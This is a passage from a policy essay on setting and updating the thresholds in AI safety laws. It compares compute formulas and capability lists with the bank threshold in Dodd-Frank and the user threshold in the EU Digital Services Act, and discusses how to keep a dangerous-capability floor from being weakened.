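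American courts allow Congress to delegate decisions to an agency if it provides an "intelligible principle", a standard the Supreme Court applied again in 2025. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to separate models that present catastrophic risk from the rest would probably meet that standard. The Court has also required Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of great economic or political significance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency would therefore be much less likely to lose in court if the law explicitly let it set the threshold than if it stretched a vague phrase such as "advanced model".

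Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and limits future updates to that purpose. In one of their examples, updates could cover only "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain" or models that substantially increase the risk of a stated harm. That clause would allow something close to a hybrid, since its first part follows the frontier and its second depends on a hazard. But if a court measured the increase in risk against models that people can already download, the second part would weaken each time another dangerous model became available to download.

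A formula leaves less to delegate, because the legislature has already decided how the threshold will move. Its weakness is that no government office publishes the compute of the world's largest training run, as one does for the consumer price index. That figure may be a company's secret, or the run may take place in another country. To keep companies from gaming the formula through what they disclose, a public body could collect the figures confidentially, check them and certify the result.

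### Two older thresholds

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter rules on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The rules included regular stress tests and plans for an orderly collapse. The Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some of the rules if a council of regulators recommended it, but the law had no formula for adjusting the threshold for inflation or the growth of banks.

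Congress raised the main asset threshold for banks to $250 billion in 2018. Adjusting for inflation since 2010 would have raised it to only about $58 billion. Some of the increase reflected a reasonable view that a bank with $60 billion in assets was no threat to the whole economy. But opposition to the threshold also grew during the eight years it went unchanged, and Congress then made one large change instead of several small ones.

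Silicon Valley Bank benefited from the higher threshold. In 2015, when the bank had about $40 billion in assets, its chief executive asked the Senate to raise the threshold. The bank had about $209 billion at the end of 2022, still below the new threshold, and it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser approach it adopted after the 2018 law had impeded supervision. The higher threshold was only part of the cause, because the bank was also badly managed and the Federal Reserve had kept the power to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion. But the case shows how a firm can help to raise a limit that it is about to reach.

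The EU's Digital Services Act includes a rule for updating its user threshold. The Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. If the population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must reset the number to 10% of the new total. The Commission has to adopt a delegated act to make the change, but it can't choose when to act or what number to set.

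Nobody has had to use this mechanism, because the EU's population has grown by only about 1% since 2020. It is a good model for drafting, but it isn't evidence that such rules work under strain. Governments can easily measure population and platforms can't manipulate it, whereas frontier training compute is not easy to measure and can be manipulated. At a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, compute would also pass a 5% trigger about every 12 days. A rule for AI would need a larger trigger, such as a doubling of the largest verified training run, which at that rate would happen every five or six months.

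The Digital Services Act also handles firms near the threshold sensibly. The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a platform, and a platform leaves the category only after a full year below the threshold. An AI law could copy the notice period for its lighter duties. A year's wait would be too long for a top tier where even a record-breaking model stays for about 18 months.

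### Keeping the floor from rising

The floor, by contrast, needs protection from pressure to loosen it. Each company that comes under it has a reason to ask for an exemption. Governments may join in if they think the rules hold back their own firms, as France and Germany did over the EU's threshold. Companies do sometimes seek stricter rules. Anthropic, for example, has asked for a lower compute threshold for large developers. But a start-up newly covered by the rules is likely to lobby harder than the public, which is unaware of them.

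A list of dangerous capabilities is harder to weaken than a compute threshold. A regulator can present a change from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as a technical adjustment, but would find it much harder to justify deleting "can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon" from a public list. The law can make removal harder still by requiring independent evidence and public comment before a regulator removes a hazard, but not before it provisionally lists one. The FRONTIER Act instead makes loosening easier than tightening, since its regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

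Opponents could also weaken the floor without changing the list. They could ask for a higher pass mark on the test, so that a model had to help more novices before it counted as dangerous, or for a higher compute threshold at which developers must screen their models. If that threshold rose from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, the start-up in the earlier examples would never have to run the test. Changes to the pass mark and the screening threshold therefore need the same safeguards as changes to the list.

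Regulators need to take similar care with exemptions. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that a model might escape some duties if it has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of use. That is reasonable for a top tier, which is meant to give people time to learn about new models, but it would be dangerous for a floor covering biological weapons, because months without an attack are very little evidence of what the model could do.

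A legislature cannot stop a later one from repealing the floor, and repeal will sometimes be right because society's defences have improved. A more likely failure is that the floor stays in the law while the regulator lacks the staff to check anyone's tests. Legislators could make that visible by requiring a yearly report of how many models developers screened, how many of their tests the regulator repeated and how often the results differed.
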